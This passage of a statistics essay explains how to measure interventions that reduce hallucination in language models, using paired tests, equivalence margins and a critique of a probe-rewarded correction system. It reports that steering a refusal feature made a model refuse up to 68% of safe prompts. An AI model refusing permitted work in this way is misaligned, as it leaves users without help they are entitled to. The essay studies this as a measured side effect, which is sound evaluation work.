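Both interventions remove a quarter of the hallucinations. But for someone who reads ten answers a day, the first would prevent one hallucination a day and the second would prevent one every ten days.

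Doctors and patients tend to overestimate a treatment's effect when they see only the relative figure, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials. It recommends giving the absolute figure too. *Relative risk reduction is not enough* (Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo, 2026) discusses a diabetes drug whose trial reported a 21% lower hazard of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. Over about 16 months, 4.8% of patients on placebo had such an event, against 3.8% on the drug, so doctors had to treat about 100 people to prevent one event.

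The odds ratio is the easiest of the four to misread. In the table, an odds ratio of 0.64 corresponds to a 25% reduction in the hallucination rate, but it can be mistaken for a 36% reduction. The review *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials* lists this kind of overstatement among the drawbacks of odds ratios. The problem nearly disappears when hallucinations are rare, as when the odds ratio is 0.74 and the ratio of the two rates is 0.75.

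Each of these measures needs a confidence interval. Suppose the baseline and the steered model each answer a separate set of 1,000 questions. For the fall from 40% to 30%, the interval on the difference runs from about 6 to 14 points, which means the intervention avoids one hallucination per 7 to 17 answers. For the fall from 4% to 3%, the interval runs from a reduction of 2.6 points to an increase of 0.6, so the intervention might avoid as many as one hallucination per 38 answers, have no effect, or add as many as one per 160 or so. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, point out that intervals on the number needed to treat are confusing when they include no effect, because an ineffective treatment has a number needed to treat of infinity. The interval on the absolute difference is easier to read.

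### Fixed answers and newly broken ones

All four measures describe a net change. If an intervention reduces a model's wrong answers from 40 to 30 out of 100, it may have fixed 10 answers and broken none, or fixed 25 and broken 15. The glossary of *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* uses the term "net" relative risk reduction because the figure is the benefit of a treatment minus its harm.

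The difference matters when someone uses the intervention on easier questions. The second version fixed 25 of 40 wrong answers (63%) and broke 15 of 60 correct ones (25%). If those rates hold on a set where the baseline gets only 10 of 100 questions wrong, the intervention will fix about 6 answers and break about 22, raising the hallucination rate from 10% to 26%. The 25% relative reduction isn't enough to predict this increase, so a study should report how many answers the intervention fixed and how many it broke, preferably for each type of question.

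An intervention can also cause other harm, such as replacing correct answers with refusals. Reporting the benefit and the harm as absolute figures makes them easier to compare. In an example from Zaitoon and colleagues, aspirin lowered the risk of a serious vascular event in people with diabetes by 1.1 percentage points and raised their risk of major bleeding by 0.9 points.

### The smallest reduction worth having

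People who design clinical trials choose a target difference before they collect data. The *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* describes it as a difference that at least one key group, such as patients or clinicians, considers realistic or important. Some statisticians want it to be both, according to *Specifying the target difference in the primary outcome*. Researchers who choose the target after seeing the result can easily convince themselves that whatever difference they found was worthwhile.

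For a language model, one can often get the threshold from costs:

smallest worthwhile reduction = (added running cost per answer + cost of good answers lost, per answer) / cost of one hallucination

Suppose a hallucinated reply to a customer costs a company $2 in staff time. Steering adds $0.01 of computing per answer. It also turns 2 in every 100 answers from correct ones into refusals, which cost $0.50 each, adding another $0.01 per answer. The break-even reduction in the hallucination rate is therefore $0.02 / $2, or 1 percentage point. A fall from 4% to 3% just breaks even, while a fall from 40% to 30% saves $0.20 per answer, ten times what steering costs.

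The comparison should also include simpler methods. If a prompt telling the model to decline when unsure already lowers the rate from 40% to 33%, steering that lowers it to 30% improves on the prompt by 3 percentage points, rather than the full 10. Fine-tuning, which means further training on example outputs, should be included for the same reason. A feature intervention that needs access to the model's activations and a trained probe has to beat these methods by enough to justify the extra work.

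### How the system behind the 58% works

Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, report a 58% reduction in hallucination. This result is a good test of these ideas because their appendix gives enough detail to analyze it closely. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that Google trained to follow instructions.

Prasad and colleagues first needed labels for the probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted about 5 million claims from some 77,000 of Gemma's responses and checked each claim twice by web search. The researchers kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. The final labels were 65% supported, 23% not supported and 12% undecided.

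Two of the probes monitor Gemma's text and flag any claim they score as at least 70% likely to be false. Gemma then maintains, retracts or corrects the claim in a short passage that reads as if the writer had noticed a mistake.

The reward for a correction is mostly a probe's estimate of whether it fixes the error. For retractions, Prasad and colleagues scaled the probe's score down to 65% to favor corrections when the model can make them. Maintaining a flagged claim gets no reward. The original Gemma also checks that each passage is readable and specific. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can raise its score only by changing the text it writes, not its own activations.

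The headline version uses best-of-32 sampling. The trained model writes 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim. The system takes the most common choice among maintain, retract and correct, then keeps the candidate with the highest probe score.

### Where the 58% comes from

The denominator is the number of false claims per response from the original Gemma, which averaged 17.5. The formula is:

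reduction = 1 − (false claims made + true claims wrongly challenged − false claims resolved) / false claims made by the original model

With best-of-32 sampling, that gives 1 − (9.6 + 0.9 − 3.1) / 17.5, or 58%. The table applies the same formula to the other versions they tested, using the averages over three seeds in their appendix. The exception is the fine-tuned model, whose result comes from a single seed and for which they give only percentages.

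| System | False claims made per response | Left after corrections | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma alone | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original Gemma with monitor, corrections in the text | 13.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma with monitor, corrections kept separate | 15.8 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma with monitor, corrections in the text | | | 39% |
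| Trained Gemma with monitor, corrections in the text, one sample | 9.7 | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same with best-of-32 sampling | 9.6 | 7.4 | 58% |

In these counts, training accounts for the fall from 17.5 to 15.8 (10% of the original 17.5), placing corrections in the text accounts for the fall from 15.8 to 9.6 (35%), and resolved errors account for the fall from 9.6 to 7.4 (13%).

The 10% is a side effect, since the reward applies only to the corrections and retractions, not to the responses. Someone who keeps the original model and adds the monitor should expect a 31% reduction, most of which comes from the corrections' effect on later text. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that part of the 35% also comes from where the corrections are placed rather than from their quality.

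The 58% reduction is in the number of false claims, and the average response still contains about 7, so very few responses can be free of them. Describing the result as "58% less likely to hallucinate" is therefore misleading.

The fine-tuned model is the most useful comparison for judging the reward. It learned from the same graded corrections and retractions that trained the probes, and with the monitor it reached 39%. Reinforcement learning therefore adds about 17 points with one sample per flagged claim. There is no comparison with a prompt that asks Gemma to state only what it is sure of, which would have been a natural test because the prompts used to collect the training data asked for as many specific details as possible, and the test responses are just as dense with claims.

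Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes work better than asking the model. For each flagged claim, they sampled 256 candidate passages from the original Gemma and selected the best one using either the probes or Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. Selecting with the probes resolved 34% of the errors the monitor had caught, compared with 22% for Gemma's grades and 17% for a single sample. The activations evidently contain information that is missing from Gemma's grades.

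Adding best-of-32 sampling to the trained model avoids only about one more false claim per four responses. With six flags per response and passages of around 180 tokens, the extra samples total about 35,000 tokens per response, or roughly 140,000 for each additional false claim avoided. With sampling, the model also corrects slightly more of the caught errors, 22% instead of 18%, and a correction is more useful to the reader than a retraction.

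The cost of training also depends on what one includes. Prasad and colleagues put the computing cost of the probe rewards at $3,818 for the first 300 steps, about 90 times less than the $344,064 for having Gemini grade the same passages with web search. But the lower figure excludes the cost of having Gemini label the data for the probes, which would be roughly $58,000 at the same search price and with ten claims per request. With labeling included, the probes would still be several times cheaper than Gemini for a first run, and later runs could reuse them.

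### What the monitor misses and breaks

On the trained model with corrections in the text, 85% of the monitor's flags were on false claims (its precision). The monitor flagged 56% of all false claims (its recall) and missed the rest. Of the false claims it flagged, the best-of-32 system corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

The precision figure may be slightly too high. When the monitor flags a claim that isn't on Gemini's list of false claims, Gemini checks the claim again, and the flag counts as correct if Gemini now judges the claim false. Gemini doesn't recheck claims that the monitor didn't flag.

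The remaining 15% of flags are on claims that Gemini rates as true. The original Gemma maintained such claims more than a third of the time. With best-of-32 sampling, the trained model never does, as expected when maintaining a claim earns zero reward. The result is about 0.9 newly broken claims per response. In one example that Prasad and colleagues picked at random, a response on contract law mentions a sculptor called Moreau who refuses to finish a statue. The model then inserts a correction saying that no such sculptor is known, although Moreau seems to be a character invented to illustrate the rule.

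This damage is small relative to the benefit when 28% of claims are false, as in the original Gemma's responses, but it would matter more for a more accurate model. In the best-of-32 results, the corrections resolve about 32% of all false claims and damage about 1.8% of the others. If those shares stayed the same, the corrections would resolve as many claims as they damaged when about 5% of claims were false. Below that, they would damage more than they resolved, though they might still make the text that follows more accurate. The 58% reduction therefore may not hold for a model that hallucinates less.

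The average also hides the roughly 3% of responses in which an early mistaken correction derailed the rest. For example, when asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model said it had never heard of it, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

### Claims per response

The trained model made about as many claims as the original, averaging 63.4 per response against 63.6. With corrections in the text, the average fell to 59.1. The share of claims that were false and unresolved fell from 27.6% to 12.5%, a relative reduction of 55%. The smaller number of claims therefore accounts for only about 3 points of the 58% reduction in unresolved false claims per response.

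To check for a loss of quality, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini compare the original and trained models' responses to 999 prompts. Gemini rated the trained model's response better 508 times. The responses contained no corrections in the text, so this result supports the 10% version of the system. The comparison didn't test whether readers would accept the interruptions that the 58% version depends on.

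### One grader for training and testing

Gemini labelled the data that trained the probes and graded the final results, with the same prompts and tools. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that this makes most labels "internally consistent by construction". If Gemini tends to reject true but obscure claims because it can't find them online, the probes will learn to flag obscure claims, the model will learn to retract them, and Gemini will count each retraction as a hallucination resolved. The 13% is the most exposed to this problem, because it depends on Gemini's grades for passages that the model learned to write using rewards from probes trained on Gemini's labels. The 10% is less exposed, because the model received no reward for the claims being counted.

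They respond with a manual audit of more than 500 randomly sampled examples, in which they repeated the web searches and checked both the verdicts on claims and the grades for corrections. This is much better than no check, but they don't report how often Gemini was wrong. Without Gemini's sensitivity and specificity on each version of the model, readers can't correct the 58% for its errors.

The test set had 999 prompts, split almost evenly between biography, medicine, law and citations. Prasad and colleagues dropped any prompt for which a step of the grading failed. They don't report how many prompts remained or give a confidence interval for the 58%. The three seeds gave 58%, 59% and 57%, but they used the same prompts, so their agreement doesn't show how much the result would change with different prompts.

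As a rough calculation, suppose the standard deviation of the number of false claims per response equals its mean, which is probably too pessimistic. With 999 independent responses from each version, the interval around 58% would run from about 54% to 62%, so chance in the choice of prompts is a much smaller worry than the grader. The same assumption gives a range of about 2% to 18% for the trained model's own 10%. The real interval should be narrower, because both versions answered the same prompts and a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

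## Tests for a difference and for no difference

Most studies of feature interventions ask the model the same questions with and without the intervention. Comparing the two answers to each question removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others, so it is easier to tell a real change from chance. Two totals, such as 200 hallucinations before and 180 after, aren't enough for that comparison.

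### The standard error of a paired difference

Suppose those totals come from 500 questions, so the reduction is 4 percentage points. Give each question a score D, which is 1 if the intervention fixed a hallucination, −1 if it caused a new one and 0 if the label stayed the same. D is the paired difference, and a question that scores 1 or −1 is a discordant pair. If the intervention fixed f answers and broke b of them, out of n questions, the reduction is the average of D:

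reduction = (f − b) / n

The variance of any score is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Here the square of D is 1 for every discordant pair and 0 for every other question, so

variance of D = (f + b) / n − ((f − b) / n)²

standard error = √(variance of D / n)

If the intervention fixed 35 answers and broke 15, the variance is 0.1 − 0.0016 = 0.0984 and the standard error is 1.4 points. If it fixed 110 and broke 90, the totals are still 200 and 180, but the standard error doubles.

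| | 35 fixed, 15 broken | 110 fixed, 90 broken |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 4 points | 4 points |
| Paired standard error | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Paired 95% interval | 1.3 to 6.7 | −1.5 to 9.5 |
| Unpaired 95% interval | −2.0 to 10.0 | −2.0 to 10.0 |

In the second case, the intervention may have no effect on the hallucination rate or even raise it slightly.

The last row shows the result of treating the two versions as if they had answered separate sets of 500 questions. The standard error is then √(0.40 × 0.60 / 500 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 500), or 3.1 points, however many answers changed. The reduction is 1.3 standard errors, so this unpaired test does not detect the improvement in the first case.

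Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, describe the same problem for models compressed to make them cheaper to run. They calculate that the unpaired method overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 when about half of the answers are correct and 10% of the labels change. In one of their tests, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points of accuracy across several benchmarks. The unpaired error bars were too wide to reveal the loss, while the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

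A paired test requires a record of how each version did on each question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning in language models, kept the outcomes for each condition but did not link them across conditions, so it could not run a paired test on its 5,000 items. Such a test would have needed no further calls to the models.

### McNemar's test

If an intervention has no overall effect, a label that changes is as likely to go from hallucinated to sound as the other way round. The discordant pairs then behave like tosses of a fair coin. In f + b tosses, the expected number of fixes is (f + b) / 2, with a standard deviation of √(f + b) / 2. Dividing the distance between f and its expected value by this standard deviation gives McNemar's test, from 1947:

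z = (f − b) / √(f + b)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. With 35 fixes and 15 breaks, z is 20 / √50, or 2.8. With 110 fixes and 90 breaks, z is only 1.4.

The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities instead of using the normal approximation. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 in 50 tosses is about 0.007, and for 110 to 90 it is about 0.18. The exact version matters most when few labels change. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, where a new method fixes 8 answers and breaks 1. The probability of at most one break in nine tosses is (1 + 9) / 512, and doubling it to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.039. The normal approximation gives 0.02, about half as large.

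Kübler and colleagues test only whether a model got worse, so they don't double the probability. Researchers can also use a one-sided test for hallucination, but it halves the p-value, so it is only fair if they chose the direction before seeing any results.

The totals alone are enough to work out the range of possible z values. On the 96 answers in MMHal-Bench, steering by Park and colleagues lowered LLaVA-NeXT's hallucination rate from 45% to 29%, or from about 43 answers to 28. If the steering caused no new hallucinations, it fixed 15 answers and z is 3.9. At the other extreme, it fixed all 43 and caused hallucinations in 28 others, and z is 1.8. The reduction is significant unless about 60% or more of the labels changed, which seems unlikely.

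However, overall accuracy often barely changes even when many individual results do. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median share of questions whose result changed was about five times the median net change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

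### Questions about the same passage or entity

The formulas so far assume that each question is an independent draw. But as Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

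Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. For a paired comparison, the researcher takes D minus its average for each question and adds these deviations up within each cluster, meaning each passage, person or image. The next step is to square each cluster's sum and add up the squares:

clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared cluster sums) / n

If the questions in a cluster tend to change together, their deviations add up before squaring, and the standard error is larger than the ordinary formula gives. If they are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary formula's. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the standard error of one Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when Miller accounted for clustering.

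In the first example, suppose the 500 questions are about 100 people, with five questions each. If the values of D for the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2. The standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.1 points and the interval widens to between −0.1 and 8.1, so the improvement is no longer significant. Such correlation is likely with features like the unknown-entity feature that Ferrando and colleagues found, because the feature responds to a name and so affects every question about that person.

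Claims in a long answer also form a cluster. In Prasad and colleagues' tests, the original Gemma made about 63,000 claims in response to 999 prompts. Treating those claims as independent observations would make the interval far too narrow.

Miller also recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores. This reduces the noise from randomness in the model's wording, but not the uncertainty from which questions the benchmark happens to include. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the wording is, just to get more stable scores, because that changes the behaviour under study.

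### When the normal approximation fails

Most of Miller's methods rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept relying on the theorem for benchmarks with thousands of questions but object to it for those with fewer than a few hundred.

They tested their objection by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and generated 200 sets of results for each one, at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Then they counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal distribution contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often.

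The normal interval also fails when every answer gets the same label. If a steered model refuses all 100 questions about unknown entities, its estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer one of two alternatives for a single rate:

- The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would be compatible with the result, using the standard error that each rate would imply. For 100 refusals out of 100, it runs from 96.3% to 100%.
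- A Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. For the same data, it runs from about 96.4% to just under 100%.

For paired comparisons, only the Bayesian methods came close to their stated coverage on small benchmarks. They had an advantage because they assumed a uniform distribution of accuracies, and the simulations drew from that same distribution. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the tests with other distributions and found that Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal interval.

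They found a similar weakness in clustered standard errors when data are scarce. A benchmark with 1,000 questions about ten documents is in some ways small, and so is one with 1,000 questions of which only nine change label. For yes-or-no labels on independent questions, the exact McNemar test avoids the problem, but it gives only a p-value. Researchers can also use Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals into an interval for the paired difference. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports both the p-value and the interval.

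The bootstrap is another common way to get an interval. The researcher draws a sample of 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps the two versions' results for each question together. Each sample gives a new estimate of the reduction, and the middle 95% of the estimates from 10,000 samples form the interval. If the questions come in clusters, the researcher has to draw whole clusters.

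Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, where a formula gives almost the same answer. The bootstrap is more useful for ratios, such as the share of attempted answers that are wrong or a relative reduction. But in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, bootstrap intervals were still too narrow on small benchmarks, for both accuracy and F1 scores.

A permutation test also works for outcomes other than yes-or-no labels, such as the number of false claims per response. If the intervention does nothing, swapping the two versions' results for any prompt should make no difference. The researcher makes these swaps at random thousands of times and counts how often they produce a reduction at least as large as the observed one. For yes-or-no labels, this is the same as the exact McNemar test.

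### How many questions a study needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. A result is significant if the observed reduction exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true reduction were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would fall below the threshold by chance. For 80% power, the true reduction has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.

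Let d be the share of discordant pairs. When the reduction is small, the standard error is close to √(d / n). Setting the reduction δ equal to 2.80 × √(d / n) and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

Detecting a 2-point reduction when 10% of pairs are discordant therefore takes 7.85 × 0.1 / 0.02², or about 1,960 questions.

| Share of labels that change | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points |
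|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 490 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 980 |
| 40% | 31,400 | 7,850 | 1,960 |

Detecting a reduction half as large takes about four times as many questions. If the two versions answer separate sets of questions, detecting a fall from 40% to 38% would take about 9,300 questions for each version.

Researchers can estimate d from a small pilot study. Miller's formula also covers scores that aren't yes or no and allows for several sampled answers per question. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, so Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. In another example, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

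Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions whose result is unlikely to change, because these take compute without helping the test. They cut MMLU-Pro, a large knowledge benchmark, by almost half and kept most of the questions whose result changed. But a strong feature intervention may well cause errors on questions that a model still answers correctly after mild compression, so a study of steering should be more careful about dropping easy questions.

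### No significant difference

A small study can miss a large effect. In the example with 110 fixes and 90 breaks, the p-value is 0.18, but the interval includes a reduction of 9.5 points, so the result doesn't justify concluding either that the intervention works or that it does nothing.

Feature studies usually claim that an intervention reduces hallucination and that it leaves the model's other abilities intact. The first claim requires a test for a difference. The second requires a test for no difference, because failing to find a change in those abilities doesn't establish that they are intact.

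An equivalence test can provide evidence that a difference is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in either direction, so rejecting it supports equivalence. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out a loss of m or more and one to rule out a gain of m or more. If each test uses a 5% threshold, the researcher can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

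A non-inferiority test uses only the test for a loss. It is usually the right choice for side effects, because an improvement in another ability, such as arithmetic, is not a problem.

A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a margin of 10 points between the two languages. All 12 models for which the comparison was meaningful passed, although McNemar's test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them.

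Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, as with the target difference in a clinical trial. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call software tools, found that five comparisons fell within 7 points of zero. But a reviewer had suggested that margin after the main results were known, so the study presents the finding as exploratory. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), on memory in robot-control models, registered a margin of 7.5 points in advance. The 90% interval for the effect, from −2.3 to 4.4, fell within that margin. For another comparison in the same study, McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.30 on 59 discordant pairs, and the study states that it does not treat this result as equivalence.

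The margin also needs a reason. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that is only about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. For a language model in use, the margin can be based on how much harm an extra error does. A researcher who can't justify a margin can follow *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) and report the smallest one the data would support. In the example with 110 fixes and 90 breaks, the 90% interval runs from −0.6 to 8.6 points, so the smallest supported margin is 8.6 points.

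With 10% discordant pairs and a 2-point margin, a non-inferiority test needs about 1,550 questions for 80% power if the true difference is zero. An equivalence test needs about 2,140, because chance can push the result past either margin. Singh's equivalence tables use the smaller non-inferiority multiplier, so their counts are about 28% too low. For example, they list 2,164 questions for a typical comparison on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, but the right figure is about 3,000.

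Singh's survey of published results suggests that most evaluations can't show either a significant difference or equivalence. With a 2-point equivalence margin, about 71% of the 1,707 comparisons showed neither. Singh also examined 16 published statements that a compressed model was as good as its original and found none with a numerical margin set beforehand.

### Early evidence that steering damages other abilities

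O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, showed how large the side effects can be. They searched Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, for SAE units that were active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They fixed one of these units at a high value on every input. The table gives their results in percent, with refusals measured on the WildGuard prompts. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

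| | No steering | Unit fixed at 10 | Unit fixed at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

These losses are too large to plausibly be due to chance. They also didn't come from refusals, since O'Brien and colleagues found none among the steered model's benchmark answers. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it strongly favored option C.

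Amplifying a unit associated with Western philosophy also lowered the benchmark scores, in some cases by more than amplifying the refusal unit did. This suggests that the drop came from the method of steering rather than from refusal. By comparison, a system prompt asking the model to consider safety left MMLU at 68.0%.

The result suggests that when a study reduces hallucination by making a model decline more often, the steered model may also get more of its remaining answers wrong.

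### The benchmark scores in *Features as Rewards*

Prasad and colleagues trained their model instead of steering it, and the changes on standard benchmarks are much smaller. They ran ten benchmarks on the original and trained versions of Gemma and described the scores as similar "across the board". In their appendix, they conclude that the training "does not degrade general capabilities". This is a claim of non-inferiority, but they set no margin and ran no test.

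The appendix lists the scoring method for each benchmark but gives no question counts or error bars. The table below is therefore calculated as if Prasad and colleagues used every question in the standard test or validation set. Their GPQA scores of 26.3% and 27.3% fit this assumption, since they match 52 and 54 correct answers out of 198. The intervals are unpaired because the paper reports only totals.

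| Benchmark | Questions in full set | Original | Trained | Change | 90% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 83.8 | 83.6 | −0.2 | −1.1 to 0.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 78.1 | 78.5 | +0.4 | −1.8 to 2.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 72.5 | 72.9 | +0.4 | −2.6 to 3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 0.0 | −2.0 to 2.0 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 0.0 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
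| BBH | 6,511 | 55.4 | 55.2 | −0.2 | −1.6 to 1.2 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 69.2 | 67.2 | −2.0 | −2.9 to −1.1 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 23.3 | 23.0 | −0.3 | −1.7 to 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 72.3 | 73.0 | +0.7 | −2.2 to 3.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 26.3 | 27.3 | +1.0 | −6.3 to 8.3 |

With a margin of 2 points, the trained model passes a non-inferiority test on HellaSwag, PIQA, BBH and MATH, and narrowly fails it on ARC-Easy. On ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande, GSM8K and GPQA, its scores held steady or rose, but the data are still consistent with a loss of more than 2 points.

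On MMLU, however, the trained model is significantly worse. The 2-point fall is 3.6 unpaired standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.0003. Multiplying the p-value by ten, to allow for the ten benchmarks, still gives 0.003. The paired data are missing, but they wouldn't change the conclusion. Even if as many answers changed in both directions as the two totals allow, z would be about 3.

A loss of 2 points on MMLU means about 280 more wrong answers out of 14,042. This loss matters, though it is not disastrous, because MMLU largely tests knowledge and the training was meant to make the model more accurate about facts.

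However, the model may not have lost knowledge. On MMLU, it wrote out its reply and a program extracted the chosen option from the text. If training changed how the model phrases its answers, the program may have missed some correct ones. In an example from Singh, a different extraction rule raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. Prasad and colleagues may have had a problem of this kind, since they measured 23.3% for the original Gemma on MATH, while Google reports 83.8%. They acknowledge the discrepancies and suggest prompting, answer extraction and scoring as possible causes. Reading a sample of the MMLU replies that went from right to wrong would show whether the answers or only their format had changed.

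Low baseline scores can also hide damage. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% right. The original model's 26.3% is barely above that, and a model that had lost all its ability on these questions would get nearly the same score.

Paired data would make several of these comparisons much more informative. If 10% of the GSM8K labels changed, for example, the 90% interval would run from −0.7 to 2.1 points, and the trained model would pass. Prasad and colleagues could calculate this from their existing outputs.

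The benchmarks also tested only the trained model, without the monitor and the inserted corrections that most of the 58% reduction depends on. It is unknown whether the full system keeps its performance on mathematics or multiple-choice questions.

### Measuring and forecasting side effects

Standard benchmarks cover only some of what an intervention might change. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, initiative and admitting uncertainty, in two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model. For each behaviour they could steer reliably, they added its direction to the activations at five strengths. At each strength, they sampled four replies to each of about 96 prompts. Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

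Their analysis extends the paired comparison to several steering strengths. For each prompt, they fitted a line through the scores to estimate how fast a behaviour changes as steering gets stronger. They averaged the slopes and calculated the standard error from how much the slopes varied between prompts. Because each prompt has its own line, differences in starting score between prompts don't affect the comparison.

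Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of behaviour pairs showed a significant side effect after correction for the thousands of tests. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random directions of similar strength changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the strength of the intervention alone would not explain these effects.

In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness had the side effect of making the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. An intervention that makes a model disclose uncertainty more often may therefore also make its answers less complete, which a hallucination rate would not measure.

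Ong and colleagues treat the non-significant effects as zero. The smallest effect their design can detect is 0.10 to 0.12 points, so a behaviour they count as unchanged may still have changed by less than that. Treating these effects as zero may be good enough for mapping the main side effects, but someone who needs to show that a particular behaviour is unaffected should set an equivalence margin and check that the confidence interval falls within it.

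They also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. Using ordinary text, they trained a probe for each behaviour and a linear map that estimates how a change at one layer affects a later one. To predict a steering direction's side effects, they applied the map to it and read the result with the probes. For the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the method got the direction of the effect right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Comparing the steering directions with each other, a common shortcut, explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

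The forecasts rank the likely side effects and give their direction, but not their size in points. A researcher could use the forecasts to decide which behaviours to test, but would still have to run the steered model to check whether a loss stays within the margin.

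## Variation between runs, seeds and fitted features

The confidence intervals in the previous section reflect only how much a result might change with different questions. Repeating the experiment with a new random seed could also change the result, because the second run could give different answers, select different neurons or, if it involved training, produce a different model.

### Where the variation comes from

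| Source | What changes between runs | How to average it out |
|---|---|---|
| Text sampling | The wording of each answer | More answers, or more questions |
| Hardware | Tiny rounding errors | More answers, or more questions |
| Data split | Which questions train the feature | More splits |
| Probe fitting | The direction or neurons selected | More refits |
| SAE training | Which units exist at all | More SAEs |
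| Model training | The model's weights | More training runs |

Text sampling is the easiest source of variation to measure. *Jais 3* (2026) tests the family of Arabic language models of the same name and reports three runs on each benchmark that differed only in the seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but on one benchmark with only 100 questions, the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points.

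At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but its output can still vary between runs, as *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) notes. Graphics processors round every sum, and the order in which they add numbers can vary. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

Text sampling and rounding affect each answer more or less separately, so their effects tend to cancel out over many questions. A new probe, SAE or trained model affects all the answers together, so adding questions won't cancel out its effect.

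### Between-question and between-run variance

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. If a benchmark has N questions and the model answers each one R times, then

variance of the score = (B + W / R) / N

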